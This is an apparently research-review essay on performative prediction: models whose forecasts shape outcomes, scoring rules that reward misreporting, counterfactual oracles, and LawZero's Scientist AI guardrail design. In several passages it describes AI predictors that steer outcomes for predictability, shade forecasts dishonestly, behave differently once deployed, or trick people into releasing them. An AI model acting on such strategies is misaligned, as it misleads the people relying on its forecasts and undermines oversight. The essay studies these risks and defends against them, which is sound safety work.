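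Even clear evidence that a model had planned a rhyme would not show that it was making its text easier to predict. Poets plan their rhymes, so the words in the middle of a line depend on the word at the end. A model that guesses the ending can therefore predict the middle better, and a predictor that ignored the consequences of its predictions would do the same. When the model writes a poem, it follows the plan that the form requires. The same applies to a story in which a villain sets a trap in chapter one and springs it in chapter nine.

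A model's choice of rhymes would count as steering only if it favoured predictable rhymes more than its training data do. Suppose that after a certain kind of first line, poets choose an obvious rhyme 40% of the time. A model that matches the data will do the same, however far ahead it plans. If a model predicted the poets' own rhymes accurately but chose the obvious rhyme 70% of the time under unaltered sampling, there would be reason to suspect steering.

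### Looking for a preference for easy text

Murphy and Kinniment set out to find foresight in post-trained models. They gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT models 1,088 prompts asking for a random choice between two answers, one toxic (abusive or false) and the other harmless. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters "A" and "B", which labelled the answers. The base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, while three of the four InstructGPT models avoided the letter of the toxic answer. When both answers were toxic or both were harmless, the preference largely disappeared.

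Because the letters themselves are neutral, Murphy and Kinniment first thought the models were anticipating the text that would follow. They later realised that a myopic model could also learn to avoid the toxic answer's letter, by associating it with the toxic words next to it in the prompt. They planned a follow-up that compared prompts where the letter alone would be a full answer with prompts that required repeating the whole sentence. If models avoided the toxic option more strongly when they had to repeat the sentence, that would suggest that the later text mattered.

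That experiment is about a preference for inoffensive text that the models learned in post-training. For base models, the example with "this" and the row of a's is a better test. If a model samples in proportion to the data, the odd symbols should follow "this" about 10 times in 100,000 completions. A much higher rate would suggest that the model was choosing text for its predictability, provided it predicted the right rate on real text. Murphy and Kinniment said they would be surprised to see this in GPT-3, but they thought the test was worth running if people came to rely on base models as a safer alternative.

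Predictable text doesn't by itself show that a model is working to make its predictions true. Hubinger and colleagues mention that GPT-3's base model tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can produce this behaviour even if the model has no preference for easy text. Once a phrase has occurred twice, a third occurrence may be the most likely continuation, and each repetition makes the next more likely. A model can get stuck this way without considering how its choice of token affects later ones.

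Krueger's tests don't transfer easily to a finished language model either. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) explains that they were designed to compare learning methods, whereas a finished model has to learn the goal of the game somehow. If a prompt describes the game, the model may cooperate because it is imitating a sensible person who would. The post recommends training the model briefly on the game instead, rewarding only the current move, and says continued cooperation would be fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. Imitation could still explain the result, so the post also suggests using an invented language far from anything in the training data. A capable model might still recognise the test, since descriptions of it are probably in its training text.

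Hubinger and colleagues propose a test for self-fulfilling forecasts. The researcher tells a model that people will do whatever it says, then asks which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. A model that exploits its influence should favor simple experiments with predictable results. The researcher then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer, and the preference should disappear. This result could also have an innocent explanation, because a considerate person whose every suggestion was treated as an order might also suggest something simple. Hubinger and colleagues recommend giving such tests to people as well, so that only a stronger preference in the model than in people would be evidence that the model exploits its influence.

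## Which forecast is correct when the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. Once people act on a forecast in ways that affect the event, the event's probability depends on which forecast was made, so there is no single true probability for the forecast to match.

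### Forecasts that stay accurate once published

Economists worried that forecasts could change outcomes long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it wrong. The forecaster can try to allow for this reaction, but people will react to the adjusted forecast too, and then to the next one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, give this infinite regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

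Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Suppose a pollster publishes the share of the vote that a candidate will win, and some voters then drift towards the underdog. If the pollster publishes a share $s$, the candidate wins $0.66 - 0.2s$. A forecast of 60% produces 54%. Publishing 54% instead produces 55.2%, and publishing 55.2% produces 54.96%. Each correction is slightly wrong, but a forecast of 55% produces exactly 55%. A pollster who knows how voters react can solve for this number directly and publish it.

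Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an accurate forecast exists even when the forecast changes the outcome, if the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose the forecast is a single number $p$ between 0 and 1, and let $f(p)$ be the resulting outcome, also between 0 and 1. The graph of $f$ starts on or above the diagonal line $f(p) = p$, since $f(0)$ can't be negative, and ends on or below it, since $f(1)$ can't exceed 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

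If the probability of an event jumps when the published forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a navigation app publishes the probability that a small road will be jammed after a concert. If the app gives 50% or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. If it gives less than 50%, they all take the road and jam it, so no forecast is accurate. More complicated settings can lack an accurate forecast even without such a jump. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

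The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the accurate forecast when the forecaster doesn't know how people will react. Perdomo gives a method that learns from observed reactions and doesn't need continuity, as long as the forecaster can randomise. In the road example, the app could choose at random each night between publishing 50% and 49.9%. The road would jam only after the lower forecast, so it would jam on about half the nights, close to the app's average forecast. These forecasts would pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, but this is a weak kind of accuracy, because a driver who had worked out how the app's forecasts affected traffic could tell from the exact number whether the road would jam.

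### Retraining towards an accurate forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In their main example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data after the bank deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

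$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it brought about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

This comparison uses the same data for every model. Another model might still get a lower loss if the bank deployed it, because deploying it would change the data.

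Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability $p$ each week that the town's petrol stations will run dry. Drivers who read the forecast fill their tanks early, so the stations run dry with probability $0.2 + 0.5p$. The only accurate forecast is 40%, the solution to $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$.

Repeated retraining converges to this forecast without anyone solving the equation. If the newspaper first publishes 80%, shortages occur in 60% of weeks, so a model trained on those weeks predicts 60%. When the newspaper publishes 60%, shortages occur in 50% of weeks, and the following rounds give 45% and 42.5%. Each round halves the distance to 40%. Squared error and log loss both give this result because they are strictly proper.

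Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes. For squared error on a single probability, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the data must shift by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. In the petrol example they shift by half a point.

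Without this condition, retraining can fail even if an accurate forecast exists. If the event happened with probability $1 - p$ after a forecast of $p$, a forecast of 50% would be accurate, but a newspaper that started at 20% would alternate between 20% and 80% forever. The navigation app, which has no accurate forecast, would alternate between 0% and 100%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover text generation, because the data shift by exactly one point for each point the forecast changes. Every forecast is therefore stable, like the 70/30 split of the model retrained on its own outputs.

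### The forecast with the best score

Being accurate doesn't give the newspaper the best score. If it publishes $p$ and the event has probability $q = 0.2 + 0.5p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p.$$

This is lowest at $p = 0$, so the newspaper scores best by announcing that a shortage is impossible, although shortages will then occur in one week out of five.

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
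|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | infinite |
| 18% | 29% | 0.218 | 0.638 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.260 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.300 | infinite |

Like the expected log loss, the expected squared error has one term for the event's unpredictability, $q(1-q)$, and one for the forecast's distance from the actual chance, $(q-p)^2$. These terms are 0.24 and 0 for a forecast of 40%, and 0.16 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0%. The newspaper therefore gets a lower expected error by forecasting 0%, because the calmer town reduces the first term by more than the false forecast adds to the second. Log loss rules out a forecast of 0%, because a single shortage would then carry an infinite penalty, but its best forecast is also false. That forecast is about 18%, which makes the actual chance about 29%.

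The false forecast happens to do some good in this example, since fewer weeks end in a shortage. It would do harm if the event were instead that enough donors turn up at a blood bank, and a confident forecast encouraged people to come. With the same numbers, the best-scoring forecast under squared error is still 0%, and it cuts the share of weeks with enough donors from 40% to 20%.

Accuracy can also give no reason to choose one forecast over another. Suppose that drivers ignore any forecast below 50% and panic at any forecast of 50% or more, and that the chance of a shortage is 10% if they ignore the forecast and 90% if they panic. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both accurate. Each has an expected squared error of 0.09 and an expected log loss of 0.325, and no other forecast does better. Both are therefore stable and optimal, although the town runs short of petrol one week in ten under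 the first and nine weeks in ten under the second. Retraining settles on the forecast on the same side of 50% as the starting point. If calm weeks were less predictable than panicky ones, the 90% forecast would score better, as the panic forecast did in the example of the bank and its depositors.

### Changing the scoring rule

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson ask whether a better scoring rule could reward honesty. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after the forecast is published, so 40% is the only honest forecast in the petrol example.

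No strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best. For any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a public reaction that makes that forecast the only honest one but lets another score better. If the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast among those that give every outcome some chance is almost never honest.

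The petrol example shows why. If the newspaper shades its forecast from 40% to 39%, the actual chance falls to 39.5%. The half-point mismatch adds 0.000025 to the expected squared error, but the event also becomes more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.001025. For a small lie, the error added by the mismatch is proportional to the square of the lie's size, while the change in the odds is directly proportional to its size. A forecaster can therefore usually lower its expected error by shading the forecast slightly in one direction.

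A forecaster's incentive to misreport depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues derive upper limits on the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the odds it brings about. When each percentage point of forecast moves the odds by half a point, the limit for log loss is about 11 percentage points. The gap between 18% and 29% in the petrol example reaches this limit. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated reactions, using a squared-error rule. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting distribution averaged 0.10. Because the reactions were artificial, this average is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for real forecasts.

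For events with two outcomes, a specially built scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but it has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The rule uses exponential functions, and might require paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 but a few cents near 1/2. Every rule that gets the forecast equally close to honest provably has this defect. An earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), gives a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular kinds of influence.

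Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honest forecasts when there are three or more possible outcomes. They also show that when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible outcomes, so replacing log loss with another proper scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem for a language model whose forecasts affect what they predict.

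The newspaper could instead forecast the chance of a shortage with rationing and the chance without it. If its forecast influences shortages only by prompting the council to ration petrol, the forecast can't change either number. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts of this kind always have a correct answer, but that the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit it. This can happen because one of the two forecasts never gets a target, as when the adviser lies about a project so that nobody tries it.

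Hudson avoids this problem by having several forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. Making the event more predictable helps every forecaster equally, so none gains an advantage by doing it. In a toy environment, training on this objective improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour the forecasters had already learned.

One can also keep the ordinary rule and have the forecaster treat the odds as fixed while it chooses its forecast, even though the forecast will change them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a forecaster can settle only on an honest forecast. Retraining works this way, and so do prediction markets in which no trader has much weight. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where it starts. They describe a bank run for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Repeated retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast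 below 60%, and to 90% from any above it.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, judging a performative model by its accuracy can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict who will live for six months, and continues treating only the patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited.

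Suppose someone is monitoring the model on two groups of 100 patients. In the group with slow-growing tumours, 70 patients survive six months with or without treatment. In the group with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive six months with treatment and 30 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
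| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients with different outcomes. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Although twenty more patients have died, the model appears to have improved, because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations with moderate treatment effects that a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 after deployment.

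A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survive. If the hospital then retrains the model, the new model predicts 30%, the hospital still withholds treatment, and 30% survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, but these patients die at the same rate as before.

A useful model can also look inaccurate because it helped. If a hospital uses a model to find patients at high risk of a heart attack and gives them a drug that works, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model looks worse. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a similar case in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, in which a model predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and a high score prompts extra care that can prevent the readmission. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for their simple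 setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's outcome.

Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. They show that we can't tell a helpful model from a harmful one by accuracy, but they don't measure how many models in use do harm. The practice they describe does exist in small cell lung cancer, where doctors have scores meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile.

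### Choosing a standard and measuring the influence

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stability or optimality. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest risk. Perdomo likewise argues that a good predictor has to steer the data. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who randomises around 50% passes every smooth test of calibration but has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this case, while forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues see this kind of steering as the danger and think a forecast should inform the people who rely on it.

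Much of this disagreement depends on what the loss measures. Perdomo notes that it can include the outcome itself, for example by counting shortages, and then the optimal model steers outcomes towards something people want. A loss that measures only predictive accuracy, as log loss does, steers them towards whatever is predictable. Under such a loss, stability is the better standard for a forecast that people will rely on, because they can at least take the number at face value. But judging whether a calm town is better than a panicking one, or recognising the harm in the radiotherapy example, also requires some view of which outcomes are good, which stability doesn't provide.

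Stability is also easier to check in practice than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking for stability means retraining a model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Checking for optimality means working out how well every other model would have done, each on the data it would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak, so the choice between them then matters less. In the petrol example, their formula gives a maximum gap of 50 points, and the actual gap under squared error is 40.

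A forecaster may not know whether its forecasts influence the outcome. Past records can't show whether they do, because a newspaper that forecasts well will predict shortages in weeks when they were likely anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random, which makes them interventions, and comparing the outcomes. By their formula, if the chance of a shortage were 20% after a "no" forecast and 70% after a "yes", the newspaper would need about eight weeks of each forecast to detect the difference. If the chances were 20% and 21%, it would need about 12,500 weeks of each, or about 480 years in total. The test also requires publishing forecasts regardless of whether they are true, which would be hard to justify in a hospital.

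When predictions change outcomes, it is also harder to learn from a small group. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model that developers train on a sample of people who react to its predictions, and then release to a wider population that also reacts. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true, so the model looks good, but the population's reactions make them false. The researchers prove limits on how much worse the model can do after release, and apply them to German records of job seekers from 1975 to 2017, where a prediction of long unemployment can lead a job centre to offer training. The limits became looser as job centres assigned more people to training.

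## Whether training can leave a predictor indifferent to its effects

A designer can try to score only forecasts that have no effect, rather than look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when a forecast affects its outcome.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed such a system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which it is extremely intelligent, maximizes its reward, and could give an answer that tricks people into releasing it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to trick them, but also its incentive to answer well.

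Their solution is a random draw that takes place after the oracle has answered. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and then people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the answer, and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

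$$R = I_E\,S(F,o).$$

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so its best strategy is to report the expected value of $F$ given that the answer is erased. That value doesn't depend on the answer, so the guarantee of proper scoring holds again.

A base model's training resembles a series of erasures, in which the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, since nobody could react to the model's predictions of old text. But the oracle answers before a random draw decides whether people will read its answer, so it can't behave differently when they will. A language model may be able to tell training from deployment, so it may be able to behave differently when people will read its output.

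The oracle's answers are accurate only for a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once people read a forecast, a company earns 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that usually earns 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and the company then earns 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The error is a drawback for someone planning around the number, but not for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a risk should ideally prove false because people acted on it.

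The design also has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased before anyone reads it, people lose that answer, and the oracle gets only one training example per hundred questions. The automatic system has to determine the outcome by itself, so the questions must be precise. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test it even if they never see the answer. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the machine's model of the world. This loses no real answers, but the machine has to model a situation that never occurs.

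### Predicting a world that the prediction can't reach

Hubinger and colleagues consider getting a similar effect from an existing predictor by prompting it with a description of a world where people ignore its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer something strange, such as that a deceptive AI has taken over. To avoid this, they suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then state in the prompt that the generator produced that number.

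This can still arouse suspicion if the number is too rare. Suppose it comes up by chance one time in a million, and the model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to somebody having rigged the generator to produce it. After the number appears, the model should assign a 91% probability to rigging. If the number came up by chance one time in a hundred, that probability would be only 0.1%.

Other predictors are a more serious obstacle. Even if nobody reads this model's forecast, people may read the forecast of another model that predicts this one's output. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AIs.

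Another remedy is to have the model predict only the past, which its predictions can't change. One could ask about the time between the end of the training data and the completion of the model, but that period is short. One could instead describe an earlier past that differs from the real one, which allows much longer imagined histories. But the model already has information about what really happened, and its predictions may not depart from it. Because it also has evidence that it exists, its predictions might all lead to its own creation.

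A model with no influence on an outcome can still be affected by the influence of a similar model. Suppose two models come from nearly the same training, and the first predicts a run on a bank whose depositors read only the second model's forecasts. The first model may predict that the second will give the same answer it does. With the figures from the earlier bank example, its expected score would then be higher for a forecast of 99% than for 5%, just as if the depositors were reading its own forecast. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as essentially the original problem.

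These difficulties would disappear if the predictor were consequence-blind, meaning that it ignored the effects of its predictions, but Hubinger and colleagues find this property hard even to define. A prediction can have effects through its readers, through other AIs that anticipate it, and through other versions of the model that reason the same way. It can also change which questions people ask next. A model that considered only what its output causes would at least ignore effects that arise only because other models reason similarly, but Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control how a model reasons about its effects.

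### The probability that a statement is true

LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads the research, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards those effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design under the name Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalized it and proved a safety theorem about it.

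The central component, the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. A base model would instead give probabilities for the words that might follow the statement.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

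where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. The prior, $P_0$, gives a probability to every possible account of how the world works before any records come in. Updating it on the records gives the posterior.

A question therefore has a correct answer even if nobody will ever see the outcome. The prior and the existing records imply some probability that a drug works, whether or not anyone runs the trial. The definition fails only if the prior assigns zero probability to the context and the records together, as with the forbidden prompts of the artificial language. The posterior doesn't depend on the trained network, so the network can be wrong about it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' standard of correctness was nearly circular because it depended on the model's own expectations. A correct answer in this sense can still be false if the records are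 misleading.

The records come from a step called contextualization, which turns measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems into statements of fact, and everything else into records that a certain source said something at a certain time. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, note that it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about those people without necessarily coming to agree with them.

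The training also makes the Predictor estimate whether each claim in the records is true, treating its truth as a hidden fact that might explain why somebody made the claim. In the earlier drug example, the record is that a report announced success, and the right probability that the drug works is one in three. LawZero hopes this will also keep the Predictor from imitating the goals of the people who wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

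### Choosing which forecast to release

The Predictor treats each released answer as an intervention. In training, it answers questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, regardless of what it would actually have said. In the petrol example, it should reply that releasing a forecast of $q$ leads to a shortage with probability $0.2 + 0.5q$.

A separate program, the Scaffold, then decides what to release. Let $Q$ be the trained Predictor and $\tilde{Q}$ the released answer. The Scaffold looks for a self-consistent forecast, which satisfies

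$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)\big).$$

Here that gives 40%. When forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, the Scaffold chooses between them by a rule that people wrote and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. When no forecast is accurate, it can release the one that comes closest. For the navigation app, the closest forecast is 50%, but the road then stays clear, so even the best forecast is 50 points off.

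Fornasiere and colleagues say that making the Predictor's answers to these hypothetical questions accurate is an open problem. The records can't include people's reactions to this Predictor's answers, because none of its answers have been released yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding results from small artificial situations in which a released prediction affects the outcome it predicts.

### Keeping consequences out of training

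LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results. He can be accurate by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A predictor could learn such a strategy if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. Consequence invariance requires that nothing in training depend on the effects of released predictions. This excludes reinforcement learning on those effects. Taken strictly, it also excludes keeping whichever version proves most accurate after release, even though most people would judge a forecaster by that record. Selection of this kind led to steering in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers could still add the outcomes to the records for a later training run.

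Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. In one of their examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the released probability of "up" is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real probability, so every forecast in this range is accurate, as in text generation. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by favouring "up" whenever it is below 5 and "down" whenever it is above. But exchanging up and down in the future leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. If it pulls the counter towards +5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally towards −5 on the other, so it can't bring the counter to +5 from every starting position.

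It could still steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. In general, the protection is limited by the symmetries available, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many there would be in practice. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors. They admit that the symmetry would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

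### The safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold gets from the Predictor the probability $p$ of a specified harm $H$ with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a set amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance were 1% without an answer, answering would raise the log-odds by about 3.75, and the Scaffold would presumably withhold the answer.

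The theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit that the designers choose, compared with never answering. If $\nu_t$ is the distribution of Predictors that training has produced by step $t$, then

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

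Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into bands within which training loss is nearly equal. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band before training, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

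The proof only adds up the bands, so the result depends on whether the factors are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of $10^{-20000}$ would make all 10,000. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

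The tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't require. A network that systematically underrated one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the fraction might then be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous. They also expect it to be rare, but they can't calculate either factor in practice.

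The inequality itself needs little more than a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$. For it to provide real reassurance, several other things have to be true.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large |
| Training doesn't favour them by accident | $C_{\text{bad}}$ is large |
| Training never uses the effects of released answers | Training may favour dangerous Predictors directly |
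| The prior and the choice of records are neutral | The posterior itself may steer people towards harm |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Training aims at a dangerous target |
| The harm takes many coordinated errors | A single honest mistake may cause it |
| Withholding an answer is the cautious choice | Silence may cause the harm |

The guardrail's limit on each answer doesn't guarantee that the exact posterior would be safe. If the effects of separate answers added up, 500 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would raise its probability from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need a separate argument about such accumulation.

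### Approximating the posterior

Each question has a correct answer, given by the posterior, but the training program usually can't look it up. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because that would mean weighing every possible account of the world. The record supplies a target for the statement that Ptolemy wrote something, but there may be no such record for the statement that a drug works. Training then has to rely on whether the Predictor's probabilities fit together. For example, its confidence in the drug should fit how well the drug's success would explain the reports. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches zero only at the posterior, and they believe one can be built.

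They respond to the problem of intractability by saying that their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and that until then the Scaffold should leave a margin for error and abstain when the Predictor is too uncertain. They prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Choosing a safe margin also requires estimating the Predictor's error, which they leave to future work.

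*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because several causal structures can produce the same correlations. This is less of a problem if the records it learns from include other people's experiments. A commenter also pointed out that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author replied that a system limited to such material would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

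### How much the prior decides

The prior matters most for questions that the records don't settle, including many that will never have a target. Suppose two theories fit every record equally well, but one gives some future event a 90% chance and the other 10%. The event's probability is 70% under a prior that favours the first theory by three to one and 30% under a prior that favours the second by the same margin, and each answer is correct given its prior.

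Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours theories with shorter descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, a language that describes one theory in ten fewer bits gives it 1,024 times the weight. More data would eventually overcome this difference, but only if the theories disagree about something in the data. Bengio and colleagues call a posterior honest if its answers follow from the prior and the records, without influence from any preference about outcomes, and they accept that an honest posterior can be mistaken.

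More troublingly, the prior might give too much weight to an explanation of the data that involves a hostile agent. Abram Demski's index *Malign Prior Arguments* collects variations on Paul Christiano's argument that the Solomonoff prior, a well-known prior of this general kind, is malign. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related worry, that a predictor comes to treat its data as the product of a simulation. A hostile AI that ran such simulations could then influence the predictor's output.

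Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a hostile agent without being one. If an explanation involving such an agent became probable, people could discover it by questioning the Predictor, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the agent's harms would seem more likely. This works if the hostile explanation predicts the harm. An explanation that fitted all past records but falsely implied that a dangerous answer was safe would make the guardrail less cautious. This wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the posterior will capture the hazards that matter.

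### Where the choices go

When two forecasts are self-consistent, releasing one of them helps determine what happens. In Scientist AI, the Scaffold chooses which one to release. An earlier proposal, *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, also has an ordinary program call a predictor that has no goals, but it assumes an ideal predictor that never has such a choice to make.

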